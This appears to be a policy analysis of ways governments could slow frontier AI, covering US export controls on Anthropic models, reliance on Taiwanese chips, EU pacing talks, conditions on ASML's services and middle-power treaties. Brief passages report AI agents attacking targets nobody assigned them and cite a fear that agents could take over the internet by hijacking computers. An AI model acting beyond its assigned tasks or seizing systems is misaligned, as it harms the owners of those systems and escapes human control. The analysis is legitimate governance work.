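The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, partly lifted the order on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that organisations on an approved list and Anthropic's foreign employees could use Mythos 5 again. The controls on Fable 5 lasted until 30 June, and the model became available again the next day, 19 days after the order.

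Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also refused more harmless programming requests. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promised the government early access to future models, quick reports of misuse, and computing power for official testing. Lutnick kept the right to restore the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). In the same weeks, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

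The order did not forbid Anthropic to train other models, and it may even have left spare capacity on the chips that had been running Fable 5. But for two weeks Anthropic's foreign staff could not use the company's best model in their work, and Rozenshtein pointed out that some of them might be needed to fix the problem that worried the government. Shamir thought keeping the controls in place would be like telling Anthropic to stop developing models. A long ban on foreign staff would therefore have slowed training, although the government gave no sign of wanting that.

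### Europe's answer was to ask for access

European governments protested and negotiated, but did not retaliate. European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said on 14 June that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the next day that Europe was "not a security risk".

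The Commission then opened talks with the White House. Days before the order, Anthropic had been discussing access to Mythos for the EU's cybersecurity agency. The British government asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance" of getting one, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026).

In France, the presidential candidate Gabriel Attal compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz, and other politicians called for more support for Mistral AI. A few Europeans regretted the shutdown less, including Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament, who argued that Europe was better off without the models because of their cybersecurity risks.

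Many in Europe called the order a "kill switch". The IAPP disputes that the order was aimed at Europeans. Americans lost access to the models too, and export law may have been the only tool available to the US government. Shamir also finds it plausible that Washington wanted to block Fable 5 for everyone. Whatever the intent, European customers lost access, and their governments had no legal means of restoring it.

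### American and European power compared

The five tests show why a letter from the US government achieved within hours what the AI Office had not attempted five months after the break-in at Hugging Face.

| Test | United States | European governments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can order it? | The Commerce Department alone, for exports and probably for foreign access | The Commission for sales in the EU; the Dutch for machines going to Taiwan and South Korea |
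| How soon? | Hours for access to a model; a year or more for chip controls | Weeks to months under the AI Act; about a year for a halt in machine exports |
| Development or sale? | Mostly sale and use at home; development in China | Mostly sale under the AI Act; development everywhere, slowly, through machines |
| How could labs avoid it? | American labs would have to leave the country; Chinese labs rent, smuggle and distil | Labs train and sell elsewhere; chipmakers use the machines they have |
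| What retaliation? | Chinese limits on rare earths; protests from allies | American tariffs, cloud restrictions or military pressure |

American law covers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, along with Nvidia and the other firms that design their chips. Most of the labs' data centres are also in the United States. A lab would have to move nearly everything abroad to escape an American rule, and it would need export licences for the move.

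Shamir suggests that Europe could gain some influence by building data centres that the labs badly need. Demand is high enough that Anthropic agreed in May to pay its competitor xAI $1.25 billion a month for computing power. A reader commented on Shamir's essay that the June order applied to the company wherever its servers were. Europe could withhold computing power from labs it hosted, but they would still have to obey the US government.

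The United States has not yet used export controls to limit domestic AI training, and export law would be an awkward way to do it because American citizens training a model in Texas export nothing. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act to make labs report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, but the order did not limit those runs, and Trump revoked it in January 2025. A binding limit would probably need an act of Congress, but it would apply to the leading labs.

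Chinese labs would then be the main way around a freeze on American models. If they are seven months behind and kept up their present speed, they would catch up in about seven months. They might take longer, since they would have no newer American models to distil. Washington could delay them further by tightening its chip controls, but those controls have so far gained it only a few months.

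## What would happen if Taiwan stopped supplying advanced chips?

If Taiwan stopped supplying advanced chips, the world's AI computing power would stop growing within about three months. By comparison, a halt in ASML's exports would take nearly two years to set AI labs back two months. But no European government controls Taiwan's chips, and Taiwan's government has strong reasons to keep selling them, above all to the United States.

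### How much of the supply depends on Taiwan

TSMC has about 90 per cent of the world's capacity for chips of the 5-nanometre generation and finer, according to the middle estimate in Epoch AI's model of chip supply. Bloomberg Economics (2026) puts Taiwan's share of the most advanced logic chips (processors, as opposed to memory) at 62 per cent. That figure covers only factories on the island, so it excludes TSMC's plant in Arizona. It also uses 2024 capacity data and probably a broader definition of "advanced".

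The dependence is closer to total for AI chips. Nvidia's Rubin, Google's newest TPUs, Amazon's Trainium3 and AMD's MI350X are all moving to TSMC's 3-nanometre process in 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*. The main exceptions are Huawei's processors, which SMIC makes in China, and some chips that Tesla has ordered from Samsung. Samsung has the world's second-largest foundry business, but TSMC sold almost ten times as much in 2025, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market* (2026).

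TSMC also does practically all of its advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory, in Taiwan. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers used over 90 per cent of the world's supply of this packaging and of high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12 per cent of advanced processor production. Packaging and memory therefore limited the output of AI chips that year more than processor production did.

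TSMC's processors are of little use to AI labs without memory from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea. SK Hynix in turn relies on TSMC to make the logic chip at the bottom of its newest memory stacks, while Samsung makes its own. Micron produces much of its memory in Taiwan.

### What Arizona, Samsung and Intel could replace

TSMC's first Arizona plant has made 4-nanometre chips in volume since late 2024, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). TSMC said in 2022 that its first two plants there would together make more than 600,000 wafers a year. If the first makes half of that, it produces about 75,000 a quarter. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC made 976,000 wafers of 3- and 5-nanometre chips in the last quarter of 2025, so the plant's output would be about 8 per cent of that total.

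The second plant should start volume production of 3-nanometre chips in the third quarter of 2027 (EconoTimes, *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Phase in $265 Billion Expansion*, 2026). It won't reach full output immediately, but at 300,000 wafers a year it could supply the processors for more than 5 gigawatts of Nvidia's Rubin chips, about a quarter of what American data centres are adding in 2026. The third plant is due to receive its first machines in September 2027 (Chen, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, 2026), and TSMC aims for volume production there by the end of the decade.

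A halt in Taiwan would also delay most of the AI chips made in Arizona, because TSMC packages them in Taiwan. TSMC began early construction of a packaging plant in Arizona only in 2026. Amkor, an American packaging company, expects to open one nearby in early 2028. Intel already packages advanced chips in New Mexico and Malaysia, but TSMC's customers would have to adapt their designs to Intel's method.

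Samsung and Intel can also make advanced processors. Both had 2-nanometre products on the market in early 2026, before TSMC, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). But neither can make a chip designed for TSMC's process until engineers redesign it, which often takes a year or more. The first wafers would then need up to six months in the factory, so Nvidia or Google might wait 18 months for the first replacement chips, and longer for large numbers of them. According to Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026), companies switching to a new chip must also change their software and certify it again.

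Taiwan's position is unlikely to weaken soon. TSMC plans to build 13 factories for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan over the next few years, and five or six factories abroad, according to *台积电法说会*, 张's account of the company's October results call.

### The first three years of a stop

Suppose that all shipments from Taiwan stop on 1 January 2027, and that nobody else can make or package AI chips in useful numbers.

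Chips already in transit arrive within days, because companies send them by air. Server makers in Mexico and the United States keep building racks until they run out of parts. Bloomberg Economics expects chip inventories to last only weeks, and one missing component can hold up an entire server. Data centres might still be installing the last racks in February or March. The unfinished wafers in TSMC's factories, up to six months' production, stay in Taiwan.

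As in the estimates for lithography machines, the world's stock of AI chips starts at 1, with production of 1 a year. If two months' worth of chips has already left Taiwan, the stock peaks at:

1 + 2 ÷ 12 = 1.17

After that it shrinks as chips fail. When Meta trained a Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faulty processors and memory interrupted the run about 220 times in 54 days. If every fault had destroyed a chip, the yearly failure rate would have been:

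220 ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 = 9 per cent

Many of those chips probably worked again after a restart, so the real failure rate was lower, although chips may fail more often as they age. The table uses 9 per cent and compares the result with the stock there would be if chip production kept growing 3.3-fold a year.

| Time since the stop | AI computing power without a stop | AI computing power after a stop |
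| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 months | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1 year | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| 2 years | 9.3 | 1.0 |
| 3 years | 30.3 | 0.9 |

After a year without Taiwan's supply, the stock of chips would be about 11 months behind where it would have been, and each further month would add slightly more than a month to the delay. By the third year, chips redesigned for Samsung and Intel would probably be arriving, so the last row overstates the delay.

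If Taiwan stopped supplying advanced chips, the flow of new chips would be cut off much faster than if exports of chipmaking machines were halted, because existing factories could still add to the stock of chips without new machines.

If Taiwan stopped supplying advanced chips, labs could still run the models they have already trained, because those models run on chips already in data centres, mostly in the United States. Labs could also keep training new models. A lab could give its next model several times the compute of the last by rationing its customers' use, and it could outbid other companies for rented chips. Better algorithms could keep progress going at half its former speed or more, as they would under a fixed compute cap.

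### Could Taipei restrict exports itself?

Taiwan's government already has the legal means to restrict chip exports. Under its trade law, companies need permits to export strategic high-tech goods. They also need approval from the International Trade Administration before sending such goods to any organisation on a government list, according to WorldECR's *Taiwan adds 279 entities to export control list targeting arms proliferation*. Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to this list in June 2025.

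Taiwan's boldest use of chip controls was against South Africa, and it lasted two days. In September 2025 Taipei announced that most chips bound for South Africa would need approval in advance, after Pretoria tried to move Taiwan's representative office out of the capital. Bloomberg's *Taiwan Curbs Chip Exports to South Africa in Rare Power Move* (2025) described this as the first time Taiwan had used its chip industry as a weapon against a country close to China. The rule covered 47 products (O'Kane, *Taiwan pauses proposed South Africa export controls*, 2025). Taipei then suspended it, and the foreign ministry said that South Africa had asked for negotiations (BusinessTech, *Taiwan hits pause on South African restrictions*, 2025). The threat may have achieved something, but the episode doesn't show how enforcing the rule would have affected Taiwan. In November 2025 the foreign minister,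 Lin Chia-lung, said chip controls were still an option.

Taiwan has been cautious about restricting even AI chip exports to China. As of June 2026, sending the chips there without permission was not a crime in Taiwan, so prosecutors had to charge suspected smugglers with offences such as forging documents, according to IntelliNews' *Taiwan curbs advanced AI chip trade with China*. Taiwan was discussing tighter rules in trade talks with the US, although The Business Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China* (2026) reported that its leaders were uneasy about restricting the industry. In November, TSMC stopped some advanced production for Chinese customers without American licences to comply with new US rules, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026).

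Taiwan is firmer about keeping its newest technology at home. Its policy, known as "N-2", is that TSMC's factories abroad should use processes at least two generations behind the newest in Taiwan. When the opposition legislator Liu Shu-pin asked on 8 December what law this rested on, Wu Cheng-wen, head of the National Science and Technology Council, admitted that the rule was unwritten. The premier, Cho Jung-tai, called it a shared understanding between the government and the industry, according to 蕃新聞's *N-2原則未明文化 吳誠文：明年下半年進1.4奈米* (2026).

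Wu insisted that TSMC was following the rule, because Taiwan would have moved on to 1.4-nanometre chips by the time Arizona made 3-nanometre ones. But TSMC plans only trial production of 1.4-nanometre chips in 2027, with volume production in 2028. Taiwan makes 2-nanometre chips now, so if only volume production counts, Arizona will be one generation behind in late 2027.

Taiwan's other technology rules are legally binding. Its list of protected core technologies includes 14-nanometre and finer processes and some advanced packaging, and people who help China or other hostile forces obtain the related trade secrets face 5 to 12 years in prison (Taipei Times (2023)). Amendments passed in 2025 require companies in sensitive industries to get approval before taking key technologies abroad, and add penalties (Taipei Times (2025)). These laws make it harder to rebuild TSMC's abilities elsewhere,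 but they don't restrict sales of finished chips.

Restricting chip supplies to the United States would put Taiwan's security at risk. Taiwan depends on American weapons and hopes for American help if China attacks. North American customers also provide about three-quarters of TSMC's revenue, and its factories use American tools and software that Washington could withhold. Taiwan has been tying its industry more closely to the United States. TSMC has committed $265 billion to Arizona, and Liu told legislators that a trade deal provides for $250 billion of Taiwanese investment in the United States and the same amount in credit guarantees.

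If Taiwan imposed a short embargo, TSMC could keep its factories running and store the chips. Once the embargo ended, much of the lost growth in AI computing power would return within weeks, as fast as server makers could use the stored chips.

### What a blockade or war would cost

China could stop the chips by blockading or invading Taiwan. Bloomberg Economics considers both unlikely for now, but has modelled a year of each.

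| | Blockade | War between the US and China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assumed fall in output of advanced electronics | 60% | 75% outside China |
| Assumed fall in output of cars and other goods that use older chips | 30% | 65% outside China |
| Assumed trade between the US and China | 50% tariffs | None |
| Loss of world GDP | 5.3% | 9.6%, or $10.6 trillion |
| Loss of US GDP | 3.2% | 6.6% |
| Loss of Chinese GDP | 8.9% | 11% |
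| Loss of Taiwanese GDP | 12.5% | 40% (assumed from other wars) |

The Bloomberg Economics estimates depend heavily on the assumption that factories cut production in proportion to the chips they lose. The damage would be smaller if factories had large stockpiles, but a war would cost more than 15 per cent of world GDP if every industry that uses chips had to stop completely. Bloomberg Economics also uses a full year for each scenario to make them comparable, though it expects a real blockade to end much sooner.

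Frontier AI labs could lose funding as well as chips. Bloomberg Economics warns that its model may understate the shock to financial markets, since investors have bet so heavily on AI. A lab that could no longer raise money might struggle to pay for the chips it already rents.

A blockade could also stop the factories from running. Gas generates close to half of Taiwan's electricity, and the island stores only enough gas for about 11 days. Even undamaged factories could need months to resume exports after sitting idle.

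A war might destroy the EUV machines in Taiwan. If Taiwan has half of the world's roughly 300 machines and lost them all, ASML would need almost two years at its planned 2027 output to replace them. Chipmakers would also have to rebuild the factories and find engineers to run them.

### Earthquakes and power failures

An earthquake or power failure would probably stop production for days or weeks. After a magnitude 7.6 earthquake in 1999, chip factories in Hsinchu lost power and took a week or more to recover. In April 2024, after Taiwan's strongest earthquake since then, TSMC had more than 70 per cent of its factory equipment working again within ten hours and reported no damage to its EUV machines.

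TSMC has advanced factories in several cities along Taiwan's west coast, so one earthquake is unlikely to disable them all. A nationwide power failure could stop them all, but most would restart once the electricity returned. A month without production would delay the growth of AI computing power by about a month. TSMC could not make up the lost production quickly, because its most advanced factories have little spare capacity and, unlike after an embargo, it would have no stored chips to ship.

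### Could Europe put pressure on Taiwan?

Clingendael's *How AI Chips Became a Tool of Global Power* (2025) points out that American chip designers, ASML and TSMC depend on one another. The Dutch government could threaten to withhold new ASML EUV machines from TSMC unless it made fewer AI chips. TSMC already wants more of these machines than it can get, so it would take the threat seriously.

But Taiwan could hurt Europe sooner than the Dutch could hurt TSMC, because European factories could run short of chips within weeks, while TSMC would lose future growth. Taiwan supplies about 18 per cent of the chips that carmakers need worldwide, and Bloomberg Intelligence estimates that losing them would put up to 1.9 million BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Volkswagen vehicles at risk in 2026. TSMC is building a plant in Dresden with Bosch, Infineon and NXP, but it will mainly serve carmakers and industry,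 and its finest process will be 12 nanometres.

TSMC would also have to disappoint Nvidia and its other American customers to satisfy the Dutch government. A private exercise for European officials, which simulated a halving of Taiwan's chip exports, suggested that Taiwan would favor the United States. The officials thought their economies could cope until the delegates representing Taiwan and the United States said that the United States would get all the remaining chips because Taiwan relies on it for military support. Leonard (2026), in *The EU has a US$2 trillion Taiwan problem*, attributes this account to people familiar with the discussions.

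Europe could offer Taiwan closer political or economic ties instead of threatening it, but no EU offer could replace American military protection, and EU members would struggle to agree on one. Leonard reports that Cyprus, which held the EU's rotating presidency in the first half of 2026, routinely vetoed discussions of Taiwan for fear of setting a precedent for its own dispute with Turkey.

If a war destroyed TSMC's machines, the Dutch government would have more influence because every chipmaker would want replacements at once. It could decide whether ASML supplied new factories in Taiwan or South Korea, but not in Arizona or Japan, because the EU's general permit covers exports there.

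## Would European governments act, alone or in a coalition?

As of December 2026, European governments want frontier AI to be safer but show little sign of wanting to force it to slow down. The European Commission has offered to help the labs pace their development. Hungary wants the EU to have experts who could stop a risky model during development. No European government seems to have proposed withholding ASML's machines to slow AI, and the plans to do so come from researchers and campaigners.

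### What the lab leaders asked of governments

The talk of "pacing" came from the labs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, Anthropic's chief executive gave two reasons for it. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because labs were using it to build its successors, and the break-in at Hugging Face had shown that a large group of AI agents could attack targets nobody had given them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet by hijacking computers.

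Under this plan, labs would keep training models but improve them more slowly, and outside evaluators would confirm that each lab had spent enough time on safety. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models become critically powerful could greatly reduce the risk. By comparison, a halt in EUV exports would take about four years to delay AI computing power by roughly a year.

The essay has three steps, each with a role for governments:

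1. Outside evaluators work inside each lab with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this itself and asked governments to require it of other labs.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Governments help where the law stands in the way.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

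Soares reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the idea. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined possible legislation, including a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own development. But Amodei still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, and wants the US government to keep its export controls while it talks to China. Anthropic would therefore be an unlikely ally for a European government that wanted to cut the supply of chips to American labs.

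In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but questions whether the industry should police itself, given that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the labs' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, without argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

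The Commission could help quickly on competition law. The EU treaty bans agreements between competitors that limit "technical development", and the Commission can fine companies that make them up to 10 per cent of their worldwide turnover. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. A pact between AI labs to slow development could look similar to that agreement.

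The treaty allows such agreements if consumers get a fair share of the benefits, and in 2020 the Commission assured drug makers in writing that they could cooperate over scarce medicines. It could send the labs a similar letter without any new law. But American antitrust law would still apply, and the letter would not oblige any lab to slow down.

### What the Commission offers, and what it is building

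In her annual speech to the European Parliament on 16 September, von der Leyen used the labs' phrase when she said she would invite the main labs to discuss "how we can support ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier", according to The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026). The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026), which lists initiatives from the speech, also includes cooperation with like-minded partners on model evaluation, verification and early warning, but no limit on training.

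Members of Parliament gave the speech a mixed reception, and sceptics pointed out that most leading developers are outside Europe, according to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026). When a journalist asked about Amodei's proposal, a Commission spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce safeguards. Brando Benifei, Parliament's lead negotiator on the AI Act, prefers stronger enforcement to a ban on research.

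The speech also changed Europe's stated aim. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) contrasts it with 2025, when the Commission's president called European AI essential to the continent's independence. This time she said Europe did not need to develop the frontier technology to get the most value from it. With that aim, Europe has less to lose from a slowdown than if it were trying to win the AI race. But its companies still want the newest American models, and the Commission spent part of the summer asking Washington for access to them.

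Most of the money is going into building more AI. EU leaders discussed both the industry and its risks in Dublin on 13 November (Euronews' *EU leaders debate benefits and dangers of AI at Dublin summit* (2026)). According to Xinhua, von der Leyen said there that Europe planned seven AI "gigafactories", or large computing centres, for about €30 billion. At $50 billion per gigawatt, that would buy roughly 0.7 gigawatts, while American data centres are adding about 20 gigawatts in 2026 alone. The EU's envoy for industrial AI says Europe has 12 to 18 months to catch up (Euronews' *EU-ipari AI-megbízott* (2026)).

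European countries have also agreed to found a joint frontier lab, the European Future AI Lab, with more than €1 billion in initial funding. It should open in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. That funding is less than 1 per cent of what Meta is investing in 2026, so the lab will hardly speed up frontier development. But it would give its founders a reason to oppose a strict compute cap.

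The EU has meanwhile relaxed other parts of the AI Act. In July it adopted the Act's first amendment (Oláh, 2026, *Elfogadták az uniós MI-szabályozás első módosítását*). The amendment postponed the rules on high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI built into products such as machinery, it postponed them to August 2028. The delay does not affect the duties of frontier labs, but it shows how much weight complaints from industry carry.

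Some European politicians want further regulation of AI. In Britain, more than 100 parliamentarians had backed a call organised by the campaign group ControlAI for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems by December 2025, *The Guardian* reported. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, called for international rules in an October interview with European Newsroom and predicted that countries now unwilling to regulate AI would change their minds fairly soon. The American and Chinese governments had both rejected calls to slow down.

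### Hungary's safety team

Hungary appears to have gone further than any other EU government. In October it published an informal discussion paper proposing a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts. Bede (2026) reports in *Tanács Zoltán* that the experts could join a lab's work during development and testing, assess the risks and, if necessary, slow or stop work on a dangerous model.

Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's science and technology minister, promoted the plan at a meeting of EU ministers in Brussels on 1 December. Tanács wants the EU to seek an international agreement and thinks voluntary promises from the labs are not enough. In September, Tanács had said that AI could be "salvation or total catastrophe", according to People's Daily's *Global AI experts explore governance, innovation, applications at Budapest summit* (2026). But Tanács welcomed July's amendment to the AI Act, so Hungary seems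 concerned about frontier models rather than AI in general.

Tanács compares the team to Amodei's embedded evaluators, but their powers would differ. Anthropic's evaluators report incidents and check whether the company keeps its commitments, but they cannot halt a training run. The AI Act does not clearly give the Commission that power either, so Hungary would need new EU legislation, which the Commission would have to propose. Even then, EU experts could not enter a lab in San Francisco without its consent. The EU would have to make their access a condition of selling in Europe, and a lab that refused would lose its European income but could continue training.

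### A condition on ASML's services

Some people who work on AI risk propose using ASML as leverage without stopping its exports. The EU would let ASML service only "compliant" foundries, meaning foundries that allow only compliant AI companies to use their chips. TSMC would keep access to ASML's engineers and spare parts as long as it kept its chips from labs that broke the rules. Supporters see this as an answer to the objection that a regulated lab will move to the most permissive country, because the lab would still need chips from TSMC wherever it went.

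How much this would slow AI depends on what "compliant" means. If a lab only had to meet the AI Act's duties, it might lose days or weeks per model. If it had to stay under a compute cap, the condition would apply a European cap to training in Texas, although better algorithms would still make the cap less effective. In either case, a lab could keep the chips it already had. If only one lab refused to comply, its rivals would buy the chips it could no longer get, and overall progress might barely slow.

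TSMC also has little contact with the labs, because its chips reach them through Nvidia, server makers and cloud companies. Every contract along the way would have to include the European condition, and somebody would have to check who was using the rented chips.

Some chips would probably leak, as they did to Huawei through intermediaries despite the American controls. A large American lab would find it harder to hide, because it needs hundreds of thousands of chips, often in a few enormous data centres, and its suppliers announce their contracts with it.

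The Dutch government would probably need new legislation to impose a general condition on servicing, so it could not act quickly. The US government could also forbid American companies to accept the condition. Congress did something similar in 1977, when it barred them from joining the Arab League's boycott of Israel. Such a ban would force TSMC to choose between keeping its machines serviced and keeping its largest customers.

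Even so, a condition, unlike a plain halt, gives TSMC and the labs a way to avoid the damage. The Dutch would have to stop servicing TSMC's machines, and harm every industry that uses its chips, only if the threat failed.

### A treaty that does not wait for the superpowers

A group of researchers has drafted a much broader plan for "middle powers", countries that can neither compete seriously in the AI race nor make the United States or China stop. They want these countries to prevent anyone from developing artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. Otherwise, they argue, a middle power can only make what they call the "Vassal's Wager": ally itself with a superpower and hope that the winner respects its sovereignty.

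Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software and limit imports of AI services from non-members. They would also agree in advance on red lines for dangerous research and on the penalty for crossing each one. Penalties would start with tighter export controls and rise through targeted sanctions and broad embargoes to full economic isolation.

In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence by treating the most dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack. This would stretch international law a long way. The UN Charter recognises self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and in 1981 the Security Council unanimously condemned Israel for bombing an Iraqi nuclear reactor that Israel described as a future threat. Twenty-three of the EU's 27 members also belong to NATO, so it is hard to imagine them attacking an American data centre. If they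 established such a right, China could invoke it too.

The researchers justify these measures by arguing that AI may be winner-take-all. They expect that once a country automates all the main bottlenecks in AI research, its lead will grow until no one can resist it. The record so far does not show a growing lead, since Chinese models have stayed within months of American ones. But most of that record comes from before AI did much of the research, so it is weak evidence about what happens afterwards.

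The trade restrictions alone would combine several measures that Europe might try separately. If every country outside the United States closed its market to American labs, for example, Anthropic might fall about four months behind, or further if investors lost confidence.

Export controls could work faster if Japan and South Korea joined. Withholding Japanese photoresist or South Korean memory would reduce the supply of AI chips within months, sooner than halting Dutch machine exports could.

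### Who would have to join?

The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of world GDP and 20 per cent of world population. Until then, countries could show they were willing to join without taking on its burdens. The threshold was meant to be high enough to put real pressure on the superpowers but low enough for a coalition to reach without a superpower as a member.

Europe alone comes close to the GDP threshold but falls far short of the population threshold. The table uses UN population estimates and IMF forecasts of GDP at market exchange rates for 2026, both rounded.

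| Members | Share of world population | Share of world GDP | Enough? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU | 5.4% | 18% | No |
| EU and UK | 6.3% | 21% | No |
| EU, UK, Japan, South Korea and Canada | 8.9% | 28% | No |
| The same group with India | 27% | 32% | Yes |
| The same group with Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil | 21% | 32% | Yes |
| EU and India | 23% | 21% | Yes |
| Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea | 3.3% | 11% | No |

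Twenty per cent of the world's 8.3 billion people is 1.66 billion. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada have about 740 million, so they would need another 920 million. Adding India, which has nearly 1.5 billion, would be enough. Without India, they would need several of the next most populous countries.

India would be hard to persuade. It never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considers discriminatory because the treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and denies them to everyone else. India might take much the same view of a treaty that stopped AI development while American companies held the best models. In February 2026, India also joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group.

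The last row shows a problem with the thresholds. The Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea could together stop most growth in AI chip production, yet they have barely half the required GDP and a sixth of the required population. A large population adds little pressure on a chip supply chain. It might make the treaty look more legitimate, and a large membership would help absorb retaliation. But a smaller treaty among the suppliers could start sooner and would not need India.

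Past treaties offer some support for starting without a superpower. The Chemical Weapons Convention bars members from trading some chemicals with non-members. The United States ratified it in April 1997, four days before it took effect, after American chemical companies had warned that they would lose exports if the country stayed out. The researchers hope for this kind of pressure, but the United States had already helped negotiate the convention and signed it.

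The Kyoto Protocol on climate change is a less encouraging case. It took effect in 2005, once at least 55 countries had ratified it, including enough industrial countries to account for 55 per cent of all industrial countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States never ratified it, and Canada later withdrew. But Kyoto had no trade penalties for non-members, so it is weak evidence about how well the proposed penalties would work.

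### A treaty led by the United States and China

The November 2025 draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California, instead relies on the United States and China to lead a coalition and make other countries follow. The middle-power treaty proposal suggests using MIRI's rules, or similar ones, to verify that nobody is building superintelligence, so the treaty would complement MIRI's agreement.

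MIRI would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require monitoring of runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. It would also cap further training of an existing model at 10^23 FLOP. These limits are far below today's frontier. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 21 times the main limit, and the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk is ten times that limit.

Owners would have to move any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips into a monitored facility. At 40 per cent of their top speed, 16 H100s perform 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second. To reach the main limit, they would need:

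10^24 ÷ (6.4 × 10^15) = 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or about five years

An unmonitored cluster could not easily break the main limit, although it could reach 10^22 FLOP in 18 days. MIRI's plan would also ban research into more efficient training, because better algorithms would otherwise make the limits useless. Countries would have to supervise researchers as well as machines, which is probably the hardest part of the plan to enforce and to persuade voters to accept.

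Europe would have a smaller but useful part in this agreement. Inspectors could track new chips from the factory more easily if ASML and Zeiss reported where every lithography machine and its main parts went. The United States would also have no reason to punish the Netherlands for restricting exports under a US-led treaty.

MIRI acknowledges that the political will for its agreement does not yet exist. The US and Chinese governments have had some contact, and in his November essay Amodei welcomes White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But a hotline would not require either country to give up any computing power.

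### Could a coalition hold together?

The United States could try to break up a coalition by pressing its members one at a time, as it did with the Dutch over China. The middle-power researchers propose that all members impose penalties together, so that retaliation also falls on everyone. Washington would then find it harder to single out one government for starting the dispute, but it could still choose whom to punish, and would probably start with the Netherlands, South Korea or Japan.

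Coalition members could share the financial cost fairly easily. ASML sells about €34 billion worth of machines a year, and replacing all of that revenue would cost the EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada about 0.1 per cent of their combined GDP. But they could not share the military risk in the same way, because American troops help to defend Japan and South Korea, and no European payment would replace those troops.

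Members might also leave or cheat, and they would be more tempted to as the price of AI chips rose. If Japan stayed out or left, Nikon could sell DUV machines to the factories that ASML had stopped supplying. The researchers, however, expect staying out to become more expensive as more countries join, because members can trade with more partners and outsiders with fewer. They even hope that each superpower will eventually fear that the other might join first. This reasoning is more convincing for a large coalition than for one that has just passed 20 per cent of world GDP, because most members of the smaller coalition would still lose more by giving up American trade than by leaving.

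ASML might threaten to move abroad. Supporters of conditional servicing admit this but don't expect a quick move. In 2024 the Dutch government promised €2.5 billion for the region around Eindhoven to keep the company from expanding elsewhere, so it takes even a hint of departure seriously. Moving would still take a long time. ASML could send many of its designs to its American subsidiaries, but most of its experienced staff would remain in Europe, and a factory in Arizona could not build an EUV machine without German mirrors.

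### Would a slowdown hand the lead to China?

US officials and some technology executives argue that slowing down would help China. A European halt in EUV exports would indeed affect the US more than China, because ASML already sells no EUV machines to China. It would reduce the supply of chips to American labs, while Chinese foundries could keep using their DUV machines.

A halt may help China less than it seems to. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, America's 7.9-fold advantage in AI computing power corresponds to a lead of about 11 months. If a halt from January 2027 left America's stock of computing power 24 per cent smaller than planned at the end of 2029 and did not affect China's, the advantage would drop to 6.0-fold and the lead to just over 9 months, a gain of about six weeks for China. In practice, Chinese labs would lose some computing power too, because they also rent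 and smuggle chips made by TSMC.

A strict cap on American labs alone would be much riskier for the US lead, since Chinese labs could catch up within months. The middle-power treaty would apply its penalties to China as well, and a coalition could also stop supplying Chinese factories with DUV machines, parts and repairs. China might respond by restricting rare earth exports, as it did in its dispute with the United States. The coalition would then face retaliation from both superpowers.

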